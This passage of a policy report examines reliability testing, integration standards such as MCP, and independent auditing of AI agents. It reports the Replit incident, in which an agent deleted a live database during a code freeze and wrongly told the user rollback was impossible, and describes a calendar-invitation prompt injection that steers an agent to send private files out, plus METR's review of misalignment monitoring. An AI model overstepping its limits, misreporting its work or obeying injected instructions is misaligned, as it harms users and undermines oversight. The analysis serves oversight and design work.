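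NIST could gain more influence through government purchasing. CAISI has an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI when federal agencies buy it, according to NIST's list of the center's work. Vendors would find it harder to ignore a test that a large customer required than a voluntary guideline.

Governments have also begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, two of the areas where buyers most need help.

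MLCommons has the most detailed plan for testing agents. Companies might give agents any of thousands of tasks, and a good test for each would be expensive, so McGregor and colleagues propose a ladder of tests. On the lowest rung, existing research benchmarks suggest that agents may soon be able to do a task. MLCommons would then build a proper test of whether they can. Higher rungs test whether an agent stays within its assigned task, protects confidential information, obeys its user, copes with unusual situations and resists attack. MLCommons would build the tests for each rung only when some product seemed ready for them.

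This is a good way to save money, but the order is awkward for buyers. Predictability is on the top rung, so an agent could be on sale for a long time before MLCommons tests how predictable it is. The first version, dated December 2025, is a prototype that starts with research benchmarks for airline booking, retail orders, mobile phone support and running vending machines.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, has a working group that is meant to define accuracy, reliability and consistency for agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*, the group also covers service-level terms and recovery from failures. A shared definition of a correct result would remove one of the main obstacles to putting reliability into contracts. So far the foundation's groups have a common glossary and a map of the field, which are useful preparation for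 writing a test.

Researchers at Princeton University have gone further by measuring reliability. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, based on the team's twelve metrics. Anyone can look up a model there before buying a product built on it. The tracker uses general benchmarks, though, so a shop would still have to test the agent on its own refund policy.

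### Will the tests stay useful and fair?

Critics of standards expect them to be outdated by the time they are published. NIST is accepting comments on its November draft for 90 days, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in less time than that. Pratt heard at the Glasgow summit that standards for how to conduct an evaluation might last longer than rigid technical requirements. This is a good answer for methods, because the 3/*n* rule and the need for repeated runs will apply equally to next year's models. But buyers also need up-to-date test questions, and somebody has to keep paying for them. MLCommons proposes to organise that upkeep itself.

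Developers may also train their models to do well on a test without making them better at the work. Generating new questions for every round, with different customers, dates and amounts, stops a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on the general pattern. Such training is harmless and even welcome if the pattern is a fair sample of real refund requests, but it is a problem if the test covers only the easy part of the job.

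The other defence is to keep the questions secret, as NIST does and MLCommons partly proposes to do. Secrecy works less well if developers can enter as often as they like. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and each version is tested on 300 secret tasks. If chance alone decides which tasks each version fails, there is a 71% probability that at least one version will fail at most two tasks, an apparent failure rate of 0.7% or less. The company can then advertise that version. A secret test therefore needs a limit on entries, or a new set of questions to confirm the best score.

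The charge that established companies write the rules is harder to answer. Employees of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Intel helped develop the MLCommons ladder, alongside university researchers. The Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee, which sets requirements for new projects, has one representative from each of the foundation's eight platinum members. People who build agents know a lot about how agents fail, and a test written without them would probably be worse. But they could also favour tasks that their own products do well, or make testing too expensive for small competitors.

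Public funding would reduce this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work, so they would not depend on the companies whose products they test. But governments have their own interests. In October the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A publicly funded test would need a budget and a governing board that could survive such changes, because buyers can compare this year's failure rate with last year's only if someone keeps running the same test.

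## The case for integration standards

Supporters of integration standards think many failures start in the connections between a model and its tools, data and permissions, and they want companies to agree in advance on how those connections work. For example, a reliability test that measures how often a refund agent picks the right refund won't show whether the shop's payment software will pay that refund twice when a network connection drops.

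### Dividing the work among companies

The economic argument is that standards make modularity possible: separate firms can design parts of a product independently because they have agreed how the parts fit together. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, applies this idea to the AI supply chain. Standards specify which firm handles each function, what data passes between firms, and how firms should interpret one another's signals. Yoo argues that without standards, a single company would have to supply the whole system. Firms can also check components against the standards instead of taking their suppliers' word that the components work.

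A common interface can save a lot of integration work. Suppose there are five agents and 40 business programs. Linking every agent to every program takes 200 connectors, each with its own way of handling logins and errors. With a common interface, each agent and each program has to be adapted only once, for a total of 45 adaptations, and a sixth agent adds one more instead of 40 connectors. A shop can also replace its agent without rebuilding the links to its payment and stock software. This makes it easier to leave a bad vendor, which the market argument depends on, although the shop still has to test the new agent on its own work.

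Yoo expects each industry to need its own standards, and he wants adoption to be voluntary so that users can choose among competing approaches. His list of what a standard should contain is less helpful for AI agents because it covers performance, training data, validation methods, protection against attacks and acceptable risk, but not permissions or failed tool calls.

### The Replit database deletion

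In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language requests. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

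On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty query results, but a model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it ran the commands. The permissions explain much more. The app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could change it. The freeze existed only as text in a chat. On 20 July he tried to impose another and concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce one, and the agent broke the new freeze within seconds (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

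The agent had also told him that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier saved state, but he tried and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, and that Lemkin never published his full prompts, so outsiders can't check the exact sequence of events. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Fortune (2025) reported that he called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible.

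Replit started separating development databases from live ones that weekend. It also improved its restore functions, gave the agent access to the company's own documentation, and promised a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without risking their code. According to Replit, the agent now cannot modify a live database. It reads a copy, and changes to the live database's structure take effect only after the user approves them. According to Replit's instructions, a user must type "restore" before restoring a backup. On Replit's older system, a copied app shared a database with the original, a related weakness that lasted until the company shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

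A standard could have required most of these fixes. It could forbid test credentials that give access to live data, and require that a freeze disable the agent's write access, that a person give approval outside the chat before any mass deletion, and that the vendor show it can restore a backup. No standard could have made the model obey the eleven warnings or guaranteed that it would answer correctly about rollback, but the platform could list the available backups on screen so that nobody has to ask the model.

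These are rules for configuring a product, and software engineers were separating test data from live data long before AI agents existed. An agreed format for messages between agents and databases would not have helped Lemkin, because it would still have transmitted the deletion command.

### What a connection has to settle

The best-known integration standard for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The agent's software acts as the client and connects to each tool through a server. The main MCP software kits get almost half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July release. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the figure is evidence of wide use but not a count of the companies that rely on MCP.

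Suppose a shop connects a refund agent to its payment company's server. The server must first identify the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says client software should name itself in every request, but any program can give any name, so proof of identity has to come from login credentials. The July release made these credentials harder to misuse. For instance, a client may no longer take credentials issued by one login service and use them with another.

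The shop also has to decide what the agent is authorized to do. It might let the agent refund up to $200 per order, on the shop's own orders only, until the end of the month, and it needs a way to withdraw that permission early. MCP relies on OAuth, a web standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. OAuth can convey a broad permission such as "issue refunds", but the payment server still has to enforce the $200 limit. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes an optional extension that lets large companies manage their agents' access to all their MCP servers from one place.

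The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. MCP requires each description to define the tool's inputs, so the server can reject a refund request that has no order number. A server can also label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. The labels are optional and nobody verifies them, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

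Some actions need a person's approval because nobody can undo them. Since July, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server has been able to answer a call by asking for more information, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. The database company Supabase says this will let its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. But Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) provides only that there "SHOULD" be a person able to refuse a tool call, which in technical specifications is a recommendation that developers can depart from for good reason. A refund agent that never asks for approval can therefore comply with MCP.

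If a customer disputes a refund, the shop needs a log of which agent asked for it, on whose authority, and what the server did. MCP is phasing out its own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry, a general standard for tracing requests across programs. Each company still decides what to record and how long to keep it.

The two sides also have to handle new versions. Every MCP request includes the version of the protocol it uses, and a server that doesn't support that version replies with a list of the versions it does support. This catches changes to MCP but can miss changes to the tool. If the payment company switches its "amount" field from cents to dollars, a request to refund 8,000 is still valid, but a refund meant to be $80 becomes $8,000.

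Connections that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison warns against letting the same agent read private data, read content from strangers, and send information out. An attacker can then hide instructions in a calendar invitation, and the model may follow them, using one tool to fetch private files and another to send them away. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack using an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. This seriously limits the modularity argument, because modular design works well when parts affect one another only through agreed interfaces, and a model can carry instructions from any tool to any other.

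### A refund paid twice

Errors that produce a message are fairly easy to handle, but a missing reply is much harder. If a tool reports that a date is in the past, the client passes the message to the model, which can correct the date and try again.

Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund. The payment server sends the money, but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives. The agent's software can't determine whether the refund failed or only the reply did. Under the July rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client that wants to try again must send a new request with a new request ID. The payment server treats this as a second refund and pays another $80. According to MCP's design record, servers should treat a dropped connection as a cancellation, but a server can't cancel a refund it has already sent.

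A shop that makes 100,000 refunds a year and loses one confirmation in 1,000 would pay about 100 customers twice if it retried those refunds. Several layers of software may each retry without knowing about the others, which could make the problem worse. Three layers that each try three times can send 27 requests for one refund. tianpan.co (2026) describes retries three or four layers deep, and the model may also decide to call the tool again.

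The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for the refund itself that stays the same however many messages the client sends about it. Munjal, in *Why MCP actions aren't as safe as you think*, recommends it in a talk for developers. It works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates a key, say R-7F3A, and saves it with the order number and amount.
2. The client sends the refund request with the key. The payment server has no record of R-7F3A, so it pays $80 and stores the key with the result.
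3. The connection drops, and the confirmation never arrives.
4. The client sends a new request, with a new MCP request ID but the same key.
5. The server finds R-7F3A in its records and returns the stored confirmation without paying again.

Ordinary software should create the key, because a model might generate a new one on the second attempt. The server must record the key and the refund together. If it pays first and crashes before saving the key, the next attempt will pay again. When a separate bank moves the money, the server has to pass the key on to the bank or check with the bank before retrying. The server must also reject a known key that arrives with a different amount, and keep keys for longer than any client might retry.

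Even then, the key protects only against repeats of the same request. If the customer complains the next day and the agent starts a new refund for the same order, that refund will have a different key. The payment software therefore also needs a rule that total refunds on an order may not exceed what the customer paid.

MCP's core rules don't require an idempotency key, though the author of a payment tool can include one among the tool's inputs. Labeling a tool "safe to repeat" is no substitute, because the tool could still pay twice. MCP's optional system for long-running tasks helps more, since it gives the client a reference number for checking progress after a disconnection. But if the connection breaks before the number arrives, the client can't check.

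### Who runs the protocols

| Protocol or project | What it covers | What it leaves open | Who runs it, and its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting an agent to tools and data | Compulsory approval, verified tool labels, protection against repeated payments | Agentic AI Foundation; latest version July 2026 |
| Agent2Agent | Letting one agent find another and give it a task | How much of a user's authority passes to the second agent | Linux Foundation, which received it from Google in June 2025 |
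| Payment and consent standards | Proving that a person authorised an agent's purchase, and within what limits | Bad purchases within those limits | FIDO Alliance, Google, Mastercard and others; unfinished in September 2026 |
| NIST's agent work | Guidance on agents' security, identity and permissions | Any obligation to follow it | US government; launched in early 2026 |

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when the Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as the founding contributors. Anthropic said at the time that the move would not change MCP's governance and that its maintainers would stay in charge. Outsiders can propose changes, but under Model Context Protocol's guidelines a proposal stays in draft until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it.

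Agent2Agent is a protocol for agents that belong to different companies. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and gives instructions for logging in. A shop's refund agent could use the protocol to ask a courier's agent whether a parcel had come back.

The FIDO Alliance is the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs a verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and a link to a real person who can revoke that authority. He cited Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions already on the market, but said merchants and banks still need a shared way to check an agent's authority. Such a check would show that a customer had allowed an agent to spend $200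 on shoes, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong size.

### Where to write the rules

Formal standards bodies have settled procedures for objections and votes, and their documents last. MCP already depends on their work, since its login rules build on OAuth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes. But formal standards often take years to develop, whereas MCP went through two major revisions between November 2025 and July 2026.

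Industry foundations are faster and include the people who build the software. Yoo prefers private standard-setting for much the same reasons, and because companies can adopt a private standard worldwide more easily than a national law. He also says that private standards have generally been better than government ones, but he cites only a 1986 study of broadcasting and a 2001 book on high-technology markets, which are thin evidence about AI agents.

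Procurement rules can make integration standards mandatory. A hospital or city could refuse to buy any agent without idempotency keys for payments, enforced approval for deletions, and separate test and live data. These requirements need no new protocol, and the Replit case suggests they would prevent a lot of damage. Governments have less influence over the largest developers. Pyzyk (2026) observes in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* that these companies can do without US government contracts. The smaller integrators that sell to cities and hospitals are probably easier to persuade.

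The most sensible division is for formal standards bodies to handle identity and delegated authority, which change slowly and which many industries need, and for foundations to maintain the message formats. Buyers can then demand the safeguards that both groups leave optional.

### Early lock-in and the largest vendors

Agreeing on a standard too early can commit everyone to a poor design. The first versions of MCP, for example, required a server to remember each client's session, which made large services hard to run, and the July release removed sessions. If a law had required sessions in 2025, companies might still be building them.

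Frequent changes also create work, because companies must rewrite working connections whenever a change breaks older software. Under a new MCP policy, features will remain for at least twelve months after their removal is announced. The policy arrived in the same release that removed sessions, so it has yet to be tested in practice. Waiting for a perfect design also has drawbacks. Shikiar's example is the United States, which kept using magnetic-stripe payment cards for years after other countries had moved to more secure chips.

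Binding rules can avoid much of the risk of lock-in by specifying results and leaving the message format open. For example, the rule "A repeated request must not cause a second payment" would have worked equally well before and after MCP dropped sessions.

Dominance by large vendors is harder to avoid. MCP's core maintainers include engineers from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the group working on tool labels includes participants from both companies as well as Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 new members in early 2026, but the seats on its technical committee belong to platinum members. Yoo accepts that industry can capture a standard-setting process or start a race to the bottom, and the longer case for private standards in Mueller and Yoo (2025) depends on participants acting with enough urgency. Yoo replies that governments are open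 to the same criticisms, so the choice is between two imperfect options. This is fair, but it doesn't show which option is worse for agents.

The vendors do restrain one another, because none wants a rival to own the interface, and anyone can use MCP without paying Anthropic. The bigger danger is on questions where their interests align. MCP's March post reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction, while large corporate customers want tools to carry more information about risk. A committee made up mostly of agent vendors may well keep recommending human approval rather than requiring it. Banks and other large customers can join the working groups and argue for a requirement, but a small business is unlikely to have anyone to send.

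## The case for independent verification

A shop can ask its vendor for idempotency keys and a separate test database, but it usually has to take the vendor's word that both exist. Supporters of independent verification want qualified outsiders to check such claims using information that companies don't publish. A shared test gives buyers a score for the finished product, while a verifier would also examine how the company got its own test results, which model versions its staff use internally, and who had the power to delay a release.

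### Why publishing more is not enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for independent verification. It focuses on frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, which would get more work if the proposal succeeded.

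Requiring developers to publish more is a poor substitute for independent verification. A full description of how a filter detects questions about weapons would help people get past it, and developers also have trade secrets to protect. Much of what they could safely publish would mean little to customers, because customers can't judge whether a test revealed everything a model can do. Developers also choose what to disclose, often with a launch date to meet.

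Outsiders can test the public product without the company's conflict of interest, but they can't see a more powerful version that only staff use, or find out whether the company left out its worst results. An auditor with confidential access could examine the internal version and the full results and then publish a conclusion, as accountants have long done with company finances.

An audit could also ease the "lemons" problem by giving a careful vendor a way to prove to buyers that it was careful.

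Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to direct government auditing. They don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight, and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, although testers at government institutes in the United States and Britain have already found problems that developers fixed before release. Public authorities would set minimum requirements for private auditors and punish negligent ones. This supervision matters a great deal because private auditors have failed catastrophically in other industries, including at Enron and Wirecard.

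### How a correct audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give the wrong impression of a company. It might study the public version of a model while employees use another with fewer safeguards. The company might connect a new tool to the model the week after the audit. Or it might protect customer logins well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a poorly secured computer. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

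Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because an auditor who knows how much computing power the company has and what the company used it for can notice if a large training run is missing from the records.

Speed is a serious objection to auditing, since a developer may release a new model before a long audit of the old one is finished. The proposed answer is to check each thing as often as it changes. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, investigate each major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. This is sensible, but it requires a permanent relationship between auditor and developer, and automatic monitoring on that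 scale is among the parts nobody has built yet.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" could describe three weeks of testing or several years inside a company. To prevent confusion, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
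| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings, test logs, computing records, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
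| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Very difficult; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, the hardware itself, and sites visited at short notice, with several separate teams checking | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of | Not feasible; perhaps late 2027 |

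A higher AAL means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not a safer system. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But it would rely heavily on the company's own statements, and a longer search might find something. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had repeated the company's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that managers followed their own release procedure, but it would still assume that the company was not deceiving it. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception. AAL-4 is strict enough that rival countries could use it to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

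Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. A large developer can afford these audits. If 10,000 business customers relied on a $450,000 audit, it would cost $45 per customer. But an integrator with annual sales of $3 million would have to spend 10% to 20% of that on even the cheapest level, so small companies need another kind of check.

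### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said its best guess was that the claim was correct.

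METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

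This is good evidence that confidential access matters, because a reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring. It also shows that an outside review can be limited to modest conclusions, since METR could give a second opinion and explain why the evidence was weak but could not confirm that the safeguards worked. If the risk is low mostly because the models are limited, someone has to check again whenever Anthropic releases a more capable one.

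Reviewers may also depend on the company for practical help. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI provided the credits for free, and that METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may still have done excellent work, but few evaluators could have paid for the credits themselves.

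### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

Many plans for government-approved verifiers resemble a proposal by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They thought governments lacked the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves would not be answerable to the public. Under their proposal, governments would decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

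For example, a government might require that payment agents send no more than one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person. One private regulator might test agents on simulated customers, and another might monitor real payments. The government would not need to know in advance which method was better, but it would have to check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the target. Otherwise companies would choose the most lenient regulator.

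The independent verification organisation (IVO) is a recent version of this idea. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the group that sponsored California's bill, describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed private experts verify whether AI systems achieve them, and companies take part to gain customers' trust and "legal clarity". Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Compulsion was central to the regulatory market, so companies need some other reason to join the voluntary part of Fathom's plan.

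States have started cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

### What California enacted and what it dropped

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 deals with independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally.

An early draft of SB 813 gave companies a strong incentive to have their AI models and applications certified by private bodies, which California's attorney general would have approved. If a certified product injured somebody, the developer could have used the certificate as a complete defence. The next version weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence. The final law, as published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit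 "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose a certified agent wrongly sends $8,000 of a customer's money to a stranger, and the customer sues the developer. Under the first rule, she would lose once the developer proved the agent was certified. Under the second, she would have to show that the developer had been careless despite the certificate. Under the law that passed, the court can consider an audit along with the other evidence. This is much fairer to the customer, especially while nobody knows how good the audits will be, but it also removes much of the developer's reward for getting one.

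Legislators also dropped a proposed commission that would have set standards for AI systems. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes the proposal. The commission's seven members would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and a more demanding one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That objection was reasonable, but the final law doesn't assign anyone else to write the two standards.

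California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), what qualifications applicants need, and when an IVO should lose its status. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants will propose their own tests and methods, as the IVO model intends. But the state will judge the verifiers without having set the outcomes they are supposed to verify, and no company has to hire an IVO.

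From 1 January 2029, the second law allows only auditors on a public register to sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must list any faults, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state what it was unable to examine. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client while they are working on its audit, whereas an earlier draft would have stopped them from taking one for a year after the audit. The auditor must give its report to the client, but neither has to publish it.

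A change to one definition in SB 813 may matter more to buyers than any of this. An earlier version of the bill covered audits of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, effectiveness, reliability or security. The final version covers audits of a company's "internal controls, processes, or systems". An auditor could therefore approve a company's procedures for finding mistakes without measuring how many mistakes its product makes. The ISO/IEC 42001 management standard has the same weakness.

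The laws may still be useful preparation. Several recent California bills would have required independent audits, but by July 2026 none had become law with the requirement intact. Business groups had argued that there were hardly any AI auditors and no professional standards for them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards more compulsory audits. If legislators want to require audits in 2029, a list of auditors and rules for their conduct should at least already exist.

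### When a verifier finds a serious fault

Suppose an auditor discovers, two weeks before a company plans to release a new model, that the model can switch off the log of its own actions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Their agreement of 29 September 2026 is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls and have an outside auditor assess whether those controls work. A committee of the company's board then considers the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

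The board could postpone the release, but the accord gives nobody else the power to do so. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord does acknowledge that it may later make sense to turn the promises into law.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the January date. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

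California's new laws would also let the company decide what to do about a fault the auditor finds. The auditor would describe the fault in its report and could recommend a fix. The state can remove a dishonest or incompetent auditor from the register, but neither law lets the state stop the model.

Federal proposals go further. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the federal testing centre was then called, would license the verifiers. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys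 general of participating states, who could then ask a court to stop the release or impose penalties.

In July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require "very large" frontier developers to retain an IVO to judge whether their precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day in the part of the bill that covers transparency and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, highlights a stronger power, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override new state laws on third-party auditing, so California might have less to do in 2028 than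 it expected.

AI developers disagree about how independent verification should work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models with aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse releases that don't meet high safety standards. Anthropic's plan would also have independent evaluators publish their reviews and let them criticise the developer, as long as they kept confidential information secret. Fathom, which favours licensed verifiers and so has an interest in the comparison, reports that OpenAI would let developers choose their own auditors and give the government an advisory role. But OpenAI has also called for independent assessments to become compulsory at the federal level.

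| Arrangement | What could follow from a serious finding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's board decides what to do | Voluntary; companies still hiring auditors |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company decides; a court may later consider the audit if somebody sues | Law; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop the release or impose penalties | Discussion draft |
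| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary can suspend the model if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Bill in the House |
| Anthropic's plan | The government can block or deter deployment, and the public can read the review | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's plan | The government can give advice | Company proposal |

With only two weeks before the release, the commerce secretary could probably act faster than a court. A judge would examine the evidence more independently, which matters if an administration is in a dispute with the developer or wants to help a competitor. One solution would be to let the secretary impose a short suspension that expires unless a court extends it.

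Publication would be useful even if the government never stopped a release, because customers could read the finding before they signed a contract. In May, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which would require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. State officials could see the full report, but the developer would only have to publish a summary.

### Checking that an ordinary product works

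None of these federal powers would help the shop with its refund agent, because getting 5% of refunds wrong is not a critical safety incident. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines such an incident as the theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

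Brundage and colleagues cover a wider range of harm, including agents that permanently delete important files, but they too leave out minor failures. When they compared their categories with 300 recent AI incidents, one that didn't fit was a machine learning textbook with invented references. They considered the harm too small, though it might matter to a publisher who had paid for the book.

Even a perfect audit of OpenAI would not have shown that New York's chatbot gave landlords illegal advice. To find the problem, a verifier would have needed the finished chatbot, the questions people were asking it, and someone who knew the housing rules. Brundage and colleagues agree that developer audits need to be combined with checks on particular uses, but their proposal does not cover companies that only deploy models developed by others.

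For the refund agent, a verifier could draw a random sample from the shop's confidential payment records and check whether each refund was correct. It could try to send $20,000 through the payment software, cut the connection halfway through a payment, and restore a backup. It would also confirm that the shop was running the version the verifier had tested. This would probably cost far less than an audit of a frontier developer, and it would give the shop's customers and insurer a much better idea of how the product behaves.

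A commercial market for such checks is beginning to form. The AI Underwriting Company has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and Brundage and colleagues cite the company's work as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. An October 2026 arrangement paired AIUC-1 with SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on how a service company protects customer data and keeps its systems running. Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so a combined process could spare those suppliers a second audit.

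Accountants are also in a strong position under California's AB 1405, because those who follow their profession's rules will automatically satisfy most of the law's requirements on reporting and independence. They know how to sample records and stay independent of a client. They are less likely to know whether an agent will follow instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, so they will have to work with people who do. SOC 2 covers a company's controls and sets no maximum error rate for an AI product.

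Britain has concentrated on developing the AI assurance profession. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI, and to work out what skills these assessors need and what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The department thought it was too early to accredit assurance companies because the standards for judging them were still immature.

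The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) similarly reports that evaluators still struggle to design tests that measure what they want to know and can't easily predict how customers will use a system. A shop that wants a verified refund agent should therefore ask the verifier which version it tested, whose data it used, and how many refunds went wrong.

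## The case for liability and insurance

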